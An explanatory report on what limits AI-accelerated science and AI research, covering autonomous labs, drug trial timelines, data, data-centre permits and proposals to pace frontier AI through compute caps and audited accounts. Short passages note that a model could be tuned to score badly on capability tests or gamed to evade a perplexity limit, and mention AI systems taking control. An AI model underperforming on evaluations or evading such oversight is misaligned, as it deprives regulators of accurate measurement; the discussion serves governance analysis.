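In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The predicted structures gave every element its own place in the crystal. In real crystals, similar elements often share places at random, and the resulting compound may be one that chemists already know. Leeman and colleagues thought this had probably happened in two thirds of the reported successes. They also found problems with how the products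 were identified, which involves comparing the pattern of X-rays a product scatters with the pattern expected from a given arrangement of atoms. The automated analysis of these patterns was unreliable.

The A-Lab's leaders replied that they had aimed to show that an autonomous laboratory could make predicted compounds, and they accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully. The robots did mix, heat and measure materials for 17 days with little help, but the claim of 41 new materials depends on whether each one was identified correctly.

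The dispute matters for the speed of research because automation had made the products faster than experts could check them. If an expert needed a day to examine each product properly, the A-Lab's 17 days of work would take 41 days to check, and a second set of robots would only lengthen the queue. Better analysis software could shorten the checking, but if a laboratory trusts poor software, the software's errors may enter the next round of predictions.

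### A fourteen-day cycle

An invented example shows how these improvements combine. A laboratory tests how different chemicals affect human cells, with ten samples in each round. Its researchers spend four days studying the last results and planning the next round, then two days preparing the samples. The cells take six days to grow and the measurements take two more, so each cycle lasts 14 days.

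An AI system that does the thinking instantly cuts the cycle to ten days, making it 1.4 times as fast. The laboratory could then buy equipment that handles 100 samples at once, and robots that cut preparation and measurement from four days to one. The table shows how much each change speeds up the cycle.

| Laboratory | Days per round | Full rounds per year | Samples per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 | 26 | 260 |
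| Instant thinking | 10 | 36 | 360 |
| Instant thinking, 100 samples at once | 10 | 36 | 3,600 |
| The same, with faster preparation and measurement | 7 | 52 | 5,200 |

With all three changes, the laboratory tests 20 times as many samples but completes only twice as many rounds. Even if preparation and measurement became instant, the cells would still need six days, so rounds could be at most about 2.3 times as fast as before.

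Whether the number of samples or the number of rounds matters more depends on the question. If researchers are looking for one good chemical on a list of 5,000, they don't need the results of one round before starting the next, so testing 20 times as many samples at a time finishes the search about 20 times sooner. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, the number of rounds determines how long the work takes.

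Most projects are somewhere between these extremes, because a larger batch can replace some of the later rounds. Suppose a project takes 12 rounds of ten samples each, which is 168 days in the ordinary laboratory. If testing 100 samples at a time achieves the same result in six rounds, the fully equipped laboratory finishes in 42 days, four times as fast. Instant thinking alone would shorten the project to 120 days. Better-chosen experiments might also reduce the number of rounds, but the cells would still need six days in each round.

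The laboratory could also start a new batch every day instead of waiting for the previous one to finish. That would keep the robots busy and produce more data, but the researchers would have to plan six batches before seeing the result of the first. This is the problem of serial depth that Trammell describes in computing.

Six days is short for biology. To study the nerve disease ALS, researchers turn patients' cells into motor neurons, the nerve cells that control muscles, which takes about three months, according to R&D World. A laboratory can convert cells from 100 patients at once, but if it needs newly converted cells for every round, it can still complete only about four rounds a year.

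A good idea can sometimes shorten an experiment. Cell-free synthesis gives results within about a day because researchers don't have to grow a new batch of cells to test each recipe. A faster way to make motor neurons would similarly let the ALS laboratory complete more rounds. Finding one would take thought, but also many slow experiments to show that neurons made the new way behave like those made the old way.

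### Instructions and skilled hands

Most laboratories have few robots, so AI can help with physical work there only by telling people what to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much such instructions help. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

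AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, which was completing a core set of tasks. Nearly everyone found the set too hard. Four people in the group with AI completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five in the group without (6.6 percent), too few to detect anything but a large effect. On the individual task of growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

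The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a very large benefit from these models than against a smaller but still useful one. Its participants may have known what to do but lacked practical skills, such as keeping a culture free of contamination or noticing that cells look unhealthy, which have always been hard to teach through written instructions.

The models date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of what beginners could do with the models of late 2026, which might explain failures better or watch the work through a camera. It is also weak evidence about professionals, who already have the manual skill and might gain more from advice on what to test. A self-driving laboratory avoids the problem because the AI sends its instructions to machines, but the staff who prepare the materials and repair the machines still need the skills that the novices lacked.

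### Experiments that suit robots

The successful laboratories all do a narrow kind of work, in which they mix liquids or powders in standard containers and an instrument records the result as a number. Much of chemistry and some parts of biology fit that description. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI agents, told Hall that the experiments people can automate today are mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. He also said that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

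A robot saves money only when it repeats the same kind of task many times. Ginkgo's staff wrote their procedures once and used them on more than 580 plates. A researcher who changes the experiment every week would spend much of the time reprogramming and testing the equipment, and might work faster by hand. Experiments often change this much in exploratory research, where nobody yet knows what to measure. An AI system that could write and debug the procedures itself would help a great deal, but Smith and colleagues didn't let GPT-5 do this because they wanted to keep it focused on the biology.

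Anthropic's study of scientists roughly estimates that today's AI could about double research output in statistics and computer science, and that automating every non-physical step could raise it by up to 15 or 16 times. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work holds back the gains in biology and chemistry. The estimates are scenarios from an economic model, not forecasts, and they assume the physical steps stay at their present speed. Robots would raise the limit in fields where they can do those steps.

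Medicine will probably be the last field to benefit from laboratory automation. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. An AI system that learns from such tests gets few results, and those arrive late and are hard to interpret. More robots would produce more results, but many of those results would come from cells in a dish, which may respond differently from the same cells in a patient.

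Amodei's suggestion of replacing animals with cell cultures faces the same difficulty. If a culture reliably predicted how a mouse or a person would respond, laboratory robots could run thousands of copies of an experiment that is now slow. But researchers would first have to check the culture's predictions against results from animals and people, which they could collect no faster than they do now.

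## How long data, trials and permits take

A drug that works on cells still has to go through years of trials in people. Doctors spend part of that time waiting for the drug to act. The rest goes on recruiting patients, signing contracts and waiting for approval, which smarter researchers are more likely to speed up than the drug's action.

### Ten years from first trial to approval

In the United States, the FDA, which regulates medicines, and a local ethics board must review a company's plans before it can test a new drug in people, according to a guide posted by the California Courts. Testing then goes through three phases. The table gives their usual lengths according to the University of North Carolina. The FDA gives the same range for Phase 2.

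| Phase | Main question | Participants | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the drug safe, and what are its side effects? | 20 to 100 | Several months |
| 2 | Does it seem to work in patients? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years |
| 3 | Does it really work, and is it really safe? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years |

Even the longest of these add up to less than seven years, but clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers. Much of that time is spent finding patients and moving from one trial to the next. IQVIA reports that median enrolment time rose to more than 16 months in 2025. Its research arm, the IQVIA Institute, had earlier called enrolment the largest opportunity to speed up trials.

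Between trials, companies analyse results, raise money, negotiate with hospitals and apply for permission to continue. Drug Store News, citing an earlier IQVIA study, reports that these gaps total about 17 months in a typical programme, down from 32 months in 2022. Companies nearly halved the wait as the pandemic receded, which means much of it had causes other than biology.

Total development time has not fallen steadily as AI has improved. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025. But a drug that finished ten years of trials in 2025 started them around 2015, so these figures are a poor test of what current AI can do.

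### Rentosertib, from 2019 to 2030

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. In September 2026 rentosertib's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), gave the first patient a dose in what it calls the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

At the end of 2019, Insilico Medicine's software picked out TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, as a target. Another program then designed molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate ready for the last tests before human trials. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a 2026 review, gives three to five years as the usual time for this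 stage. Part of the time saved probably came from doing less laboratory work, since Insilico Medicine (2026), in its July announcement of the trial, reports making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules in each of its programmes.

AI helped much less with the later stages. Once a company has a candidate drug, "you're moving with the speed of traffic", Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). After a Phase 1 trial in healthy volunteers, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks in a Phase 2a trial, a small first test of whether it might work. Because patients joined gradually, treating them all took 16 months, from April 2023 to August 2024. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.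 With so few patients in each of the four groups, chance could explain some of that difference.

Another two years passed before Phase 3 began, even though Insilico skipped a stage. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company went straight to Phase 3 in China without a Phase 2b trial, which usually tests doses in more patients. Insilico chose to collect less evidence before Phase 3, and a company could do the same with a drug designed by people.

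The Phase 3 trial will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The length of each step in the table is calculated from the company's planned dates, as reported by Proffitt.

| Step | Planned end | Months | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 | Eligible patients who agree to join |
| Treat the last patient | November 2029 | 12 | The disease and the drug |
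| Produce initial results | December 2029 | 1 | Data checks and analysis |
| Apply for approval | March 2030 | 3 | Paperwork |
| Wait for a decision | September 2030 | 6 | The regulator |

The whole process takes four years. Recruitment takes more than half of that time because each of about 50 hospitals enrols an average of one patient every four months. Treatment, the only step whose length is set by biology, takes one year, so the company could have its approval in a year if every other step were instant.

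The time from choosing the target to the planned approval is nearly 11 years. If discovery had taken the usual three to five years, the total would have been 12 to 14 years, so AI shortened the whole process by an eighth to a quarter. Instant discovery would save only another year and a half.

### Fewer patients, or earlier answers

Better trial design could shorten recruitment by reducing the number of patients a trial needs. To compare a drug with a placebo, statisticians often estimate the number of patients in each group as

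n ≈ 16 × s² / d²

where d is the difference the drug makes and s, the standard deviation, measures how much results vary between patients. The 16 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance.

Suppose that a drug preserves 100 millilitres of lung capacity and the standard deviation, s, is 300 millilitres. A trial would then need 144 patients in each group. If an AI model could predict a third of the variance, s², from patients' earlier scans and tests, each group would need only 96. At rentosertib's planned recruitment rate, needing a third fewer patients would save nearly nine months. A drug that preserved twice as much lung capacity would save more time, because its trial would need only a quarter as many patients.

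However, smaller trials are worse at finding rare harms. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a side effect that occurs in one patient in 100, a company has to treat about 300 people, even if it can predict their lung function accurately.

The year of treatment is harder to shorten. A protein in the blood that changed within weeks might show early whether the drug was protecting the lungs, and Insilico plans to measure proteins during the trial. But researchers can't rely on such a marker until they have compared it with what happens to patients' lungs over a longer period, so the measurements could speed up later trials but not this one.

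AI can also help companies choose which drugs to put into trials. Over the most recent three years, 75 percent of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies succeeded in Phase 1, which IQVIA found encouraging compared with other programmes at similar companies. The FDA's general figure is about 70 percent, although the two may measure success differently. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so this is weak evidence that the drugs will work. Even if they do, better selection would bring more good drugs to patients from the same number of trials, but it wouldn't make any one trial shorter.

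### Regulators' attempts to go faster

Regulators have begun to shorten their reviews. Xtalks' *World Clinical Trials Day 2026 Looks at the Science, Setbacks and Systems* (2026) describes moves towards faster trial review and more flexible study methods. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut its review of selected drugs to one or two months, down from 10 to 12. That September, China's regulator introduced a 30-working-day review of applications to start trials of certain innovative drugs, half the usual 60.

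Officials can make such changes with or without better AI. IQVIA notes that agencies also want to make their countries more competitive, which gives officials a reason to act. But faster review saves little time where review is a small part of the schedule. Cutting rentosertib's planned six-month review to one month would bring approval forward by five months, whereas doubling the recruitment rate would bring it forward by 13 months.

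Companies can use AI to draft drug applications quickly, and regulators can use it to help read them. If only the companies speed up, the regulator's queue gets longer. Reviewers also need time to request missing evidence and check the answers, and a regulator that skips those checks may approve a harmful drug.

### Data that somebody has to collect

Nobody yet has a year of lung measurements from several hundred patients in a rentosertib trial, and reasoning alone cannot produce them. A model can work out what existing results imply, but when two explanations fit those results equally well, only a new observation can show which is right.

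Other useful data already exist, but hospitals or companies control access to them. American privacy rules generally let a hospital release identifiable records for research only if the patients authorise it or a review board waives that requirement. The hospital and the researchers then have to agree on who may see the records and where to keep them. A drug company's files on failed experiments could save other scientists from repeating those experiments, but the company may have no duty to share the files and may not want to help a competitor.

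AI could remove names from a hospital's records, convert the records to a common format and draft the agreements for sharing them. It could also run an analysis on the hospital's own computers, so that the records never leave. This makes agreeing easier, but the hospital still has to decide whether the benefit justifies the risk to patients' privacy.

Governments can replace many separate negotiations for access to data with one procedure, but the change takes years. The European Health Data Space, an EU law in force since March 2025, will let researchers apply to official access bodies for health data. Most of its rules on research use are not due to apply until March 2029.

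### Is algorithmic progress really progress in data?

AI companies may depend on new data more than the usual accounts of their progress suggest. Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute doesn't explain. Better training data therefore counts as algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI accepts that the name is probably misleading. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most algorithmic progress comes from data.

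*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Qwen3, a 2025 family of models from Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The two have practically identical designs and training methods, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks developers test their models on.

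Preparing this material takes money and people. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. Doctors and other experts write questions and worked answers, and programmers build copies of popular websites for AI agents to practise on.

Millidge admits to relying more on experience than on detailed evidence, and suggests training old and new model designs on both old and new data with the same compute. In later small-scale experiments along these lines, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency between 2019 and 2025, and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two thirds of the improvement. The share may be lower for large models, which probably depend less on carefully chosen data. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some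 of the most valuable design changes help large models much more than small ones, so small experiments understate their benefit.

If the two-thirds share held at full scale, it would matter for a software intelligence explosion. Suppose that AI made research on model design ten times as fast while data kept improving at the old rate. Software as a whole would then improve only four times as fast, since

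⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 1 = 4

But AI could speed up work on data too. Deciding which web pages to keep mostly takes thinking and testing, and AI researchers can try many filters on small models. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering to give a one-time boost, because it only selects from existing text. They think AI companies may find it easier to keep expanding the data they use after pretraining, and that AI systems could help design the environments where later models practise.

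Generating training data with AI works best when a machine can check the result. An AI system can write a million programming exercises, run the solutions and keep those that pass. This eases a shortage of data but requires more compute. A model could also generate records for a million imaginary patients who had taken rentosertib, but those records would reflect only what the model had already learned about the drug.

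### Permits and power for data centres

More chips need buildings and electricity, which depend on local councils, state governments and power companies. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in early 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite $85 billion in cancelled projects over three years.

Several organisations track opposition to data centres. Fortune (2026) gives the number of cancellations each year. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) also counts delays, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives a count from the climate company Relae, and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives an estimate of the investment halted.

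| Period | US projects | Value | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | – | Cancelled |
| 2025 | 25 | – | Cancelled |
| First quarter of 2026 | More than 20 | – | Cancelled |
| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

Relae's 16 cancellations were up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. But the rows don't form a single trend, because the trackers use different definitions, and Data Center Watch's own count fell between the first and second quarters.

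Some governments now restrict new data centres before a developer has proposed one. In early 2026, legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one. By September, New York had launched the first statewide moratorium on new very large (hyperscale) data centres, and Cleveland had paused new standalone data centres, according to announcements linked in Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

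Projects with permission can still lack power. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports a February forecast that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of electricity and grid equipment. *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies* (Innis, 2026) reports that delays had reduced construction in major North American markets for the first time since 2020, even though demand had pushed vacancies to an all-time low. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes the claim that half of American projects are late. It agrees that some are badly delayed, including one it now expects in 2029, but it found others on schedule.

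These losses have to be large to slow AI research much, because computing capacity is growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a company with 10 percent less capacity than it planned is only about a month behind schedule, and one with half its planned capacity is seven months behind. A company that stopped expanding for 18 months would end up with a sixth of the chips it had planned. Cancellations also take time to have an effect. Data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so a project that a town blocks today would not have added any capacity until late 2027 or 2028.

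AI could ease some of these shortages by finding sites with spare power, designing cooling that uses less water or scheduling computing for hours when electricity is plentiful. It could also prepare a permit application in an afternoon. But many opponents object to a project's effect on their land, water or electricity bills, which a better-written application doesn't change. Developers would have to change the project, pay the town more or build somewhere else, and any of these can take longer than the paperwork.

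Some projects go ahead despite local opposition. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but that construction began weeks later.

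## Limiting experiment compute on purpose

Residents who block a data centre because of its water use may slow AI research as a side effect, but some people want to slow it deliberately. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when companies develop AI systems above a chosen level of capability.

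Overseers could pace research by keeping or tightening one of its external limits. Five tests help to decide whether a particular limit is worth keeping:

- Does it bind? Limiting something that researchers already have in excess changes nothing.
- Can outsiders observe it? Otherwise they have to trust the company's word.
- Is it hard to replace? Researchers may get the same results by using more of something else.
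- What useful work does it delay? The same chips or permits may also serve medicine or safety research.
- How long will it last? Technology, money or politics may wear it away.

Experiment compute probably passes the first test. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress and says it may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. METR expected no significant compute shortage at Anthropic over the next year, but a cap below what the company would otherwise use would create one. The effect on research would depend on how well labour can make up for the missing experiments.

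### Half the chips

Suppose a regulator halves a company's experiment compute and leaves everything else alone. In the Cobb-Douglas formula that Tadepalli uses, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on experiment compute, the new speed of software progress is

0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73

of the old one, a fall of 27 percent. To get back to the old speed, the company would need 2^(0.45/0.55), or about 1.8, times as much labour.

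AI might supply that labour quickly. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that productivity rises 9 percent for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, a 1.8-fold gain takes between six and seven points, or about half a year at the recent pace of progress. The company would then do research as fast as it did before the cut, though still more slowly than if the regulator had not intervened.

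The result is very different if labour and compute are complements and AI labour is abundant. The table uses the manufacturing value of σ, about 0.71, with equal weights.

| Assumption | Fall in speed when experiment compute halves | Extra labour needed to make it up |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas (0.55 and 0.45), any amount of labour | 27% | 1.8 times |
| σ ≈ 0.71, today's labour | 31% | 2.6 times |
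| σ ≈ 0.71, ten times today's labour | 40% | 58 times |
| σ ≈ 0.71, a thousand times today's labour | 48% | No amount is enough |

In the last row, the company is already close to its ceiling, which is proportional to experiment compute. On this assumption, a cap becomes more effective as the number of AI researchers grows, which is when overseers would most want it to work. If Cobb-Douglas is right, the cap causes the same 27 percent reduction however many AI researchers there are. Nobody yet knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

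A regulator could make the effect depend less on σ by also limiting the chips that run AI researchers. If AI did nearly all the research labour, halving both inputs would halve the speed of research in all of these formulas. The company could still reduce the slowdown by switching to models that do more work per chip.

Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic's acceleration leads him to favour rules that restrict research compute. Suppose a company's researchers became four times as productive, but a rule kept its experiment compute on its old path. By his formula, its software progress would be only about half as fast as if it could expand its experiments to match. The case for a cap doesn't depend entirely on whether Anthropic expanded its experiments, because under the formula halving experiment compute slows progress by 27 percent either way.

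All of these figures are for software progress. If better methods and larger training runs each contribute half of overall AI progress, a 27 percent fall in the contribution from methods slows the total by only about 13 percent, unless the rule also limits training.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

Researchers can still learn to use chips more efficiently under a cap. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to train a language model to GPT-2's level of accuracy fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a cap that allows 100 experiments with models of a given ability this year would allow about 250 next year and 650 the year after. A company that lost half its experiment compute could run as many of these experiments as before after about nine months. If the cut slowed software progress by 27 percent, recovery would take about a year.

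A regulator would have to lower the cap by about 60 percent every year to hold the number of experiments steady. To set that schedule, the regulator would need to know how fast algorithms were improving inside AI companies, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the biggest unknowns.

The cap would restrict research for longer if researchers need near-frontier experiments. Training a GPT-2 takes less compute every year, but the largest models keep growing, so the same chips may not be able to run more experiments near that size than they can now. How long a cap would last therefore depends partly on which kind of experiment matters, which is disputed.

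Other proposals would limit the share of a company's chips that it uses for research, which is easier to apply to companies of different sizes. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a cap of 15 percent from January 2027. It would cover experiments, data generation, training and running AI researchers, when these make AI more capable. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64 percent of its compute for such research, so the cap would cut that by about three quarters. By the formula above, software progress would at first slow to between a quarter and a half of its old speed, depending on how much of the labour was human.

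But a research budget capped at 15 percent of the total still grows as the total grows. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending triples each year. If those rates continued, the capped research budget would return to its size before the cap after about 13 months at Anthropic and 16 at OpenAI, and each dollar would probably buy more computing by then.

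Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

### Counting more than the largest run

Many rules for advanced AI apply once a developer trains a large enough model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations for a model. A company could run a thousand experiments of 10^24 operations each. Each experiment would use 1 percent of the threshold, but together they would use ten times the threshold. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so rules that cover only large runs miss most of the research.

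Delaying the large runs would also leave researchers free to keep improving their methods. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that this would build up a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements. The company could apply all of them at once when a regulator approved a training run, and a foreign government might steal them before then.

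Limiting research itself would require a record of what all the company's chips do. In Larsen and Dean's proposal, the company logs every job with its owner, the type of chip and the hours it ran. For a research job, the log also identifies the code and data, and any AI agents that started the job or were started by it. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, then sorts the jobs into those that could make AI more capable and those that could not. It also reports idle chips, which could otherwise be used for unreported work.

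An outside auditor checks the totals before the public sees them. The table shows Larsen and Dean's invented example of a company's report before and after the company moves chips away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
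| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A company could cheat by mislabelling a job or by using chips that the auditor doesn't know about. In the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 15 percent for research might be using 21 percent, two fifths more than the cap allows. The cap would be weaker but still useful, because the uncapped figure in their example is 64 percent.

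They suggest a report every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company claims do not advance capabilities. They would eventually put the figures in companies' financial disclosures, or in another document where a false statement carries liability. A chief executive who could be penalized for a wrong number would have a reason to check it, and to look for work that staff had hidden.

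Some of this reporting has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, so that they can monitor such figures. It expects the figures to shift if companies agree to pace their research. Outsiders can therefore observe experiment compute in principle, but they would still need an agreed definition of research and an auditor able to find hidden chips.

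### Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's chips

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra explains that the threshold has two conditions. Capabilities must be advancing, or Anthropic must expect them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

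Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. In October, METR still found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. If Anthropic did cross the threshold in July, doing so did not visibly slow its research over the next three months. The threshold marks a speed at which Anthropic should worry, but it does not limit any of the inputs that produce that speed.

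It is also much harder to tell when a company has reached such a threshold than to count chip-hours, since reasonable methods put Anthropic's speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Under the second condition, a company that doubled its speed partly by running many more experiments could attribute the gain to compute and argue that it had not met the threshold. The word "plausibly" makes that argument harder, but people would still be arguing over how much of the gain came from compute while research ran at double speed.

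On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved chips to other models, whose allocation grew by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

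The restriction may still have achieved its purpose, which was to keep a possibly dangerous model in a safer environment. But it did little to slow research, because the chips remained available for other experiments. OpenAI concludes that people who propose controls on compute should also discuss what to do with the chips those controls free up.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements made after pretraining.

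Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the limit would help, but less than other measures. A company could cheat by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. The limit also leaves researchers free to test new methods on models whose perplexity stays above it.

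Another option is to limit the AI researchers instead of their experiments. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) considers a rule that would bar companies from using a model for AI research until it is a certain number of months old. By the rough figures above, a six-month lag would leave research labour a little over half as productive and slow software progress by about 28 percent, almost exactly as much as halving experiment compute would. The post slightly favours a compute cap but describes combining the two as ideal, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more long-term benefit. Lifland points out that enforcing a lag would also require an account of the company's chips, since the company could run its newest model on a hidden cluster.

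### Bills before Congress

American legislators have focused mostly on dangerous models and less on the speed of research. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an early version of the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. A safety group criticised this version for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it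 might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft included "sensible policies" that Congress should act on.

By early December, Congress had three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

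Requiring approval before release does little by itself to slow research, because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The draft therefore addresses the speed of research directly, but a limit on capabilities is difficult to enforce. If the regulator allowed a company to gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the recent pace at the frontier, the company might not know that a model had exceeded the limit until it had finished training it. The company could also tune a model to score badly on the tests. To prevent violations, the regulator would probably have to limit an input such as chips, and would need the kind of accounts that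 Larsen and Dean describe. Evaluators inside the company could help to check those accounts.

Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. At recent growth rates, Anthropic's spending on compute would rise eightfold in that time. The four-month burst of progress that Davidson and Houlden consider possible could be over before the regulator had the power to slow it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to attempt some form of pacing soon and fears that policymakers will choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

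### If the work moves elsewhere

Critics of compute limits say that the research would move elsewhere. OpenAI's experience shows how easily a company can move chips between projects, so a cap has to cover all of a company's research. Work could also leave the company. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a limit on the leading developers would not cover many of the world's chips. A capped company could rent some of those chips or pay a partner to run its experiments.

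An auditor could count rented chips as the company's own, though finding a secret arrangement would be difficult. An unrelated company could not replace a frontier laboratory with chips alone, because it would lack the laboratory's methods and staff. But a rival that already had both could overtake a company that slowed down alone. A rule for all companies would prevent this. Until there is one, audited accounts would at least let a company prove to its rivals that it had slowed down. Larsen and Dean hope this would make other companies more willing to slow down too.

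China is the harder case, since an American regulator cannot audit Chinese companies. Dario Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, but he opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would slow China too. Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, and they could steal algorithms or whole models, so they would have less to copy or steal if American companies discovered less.

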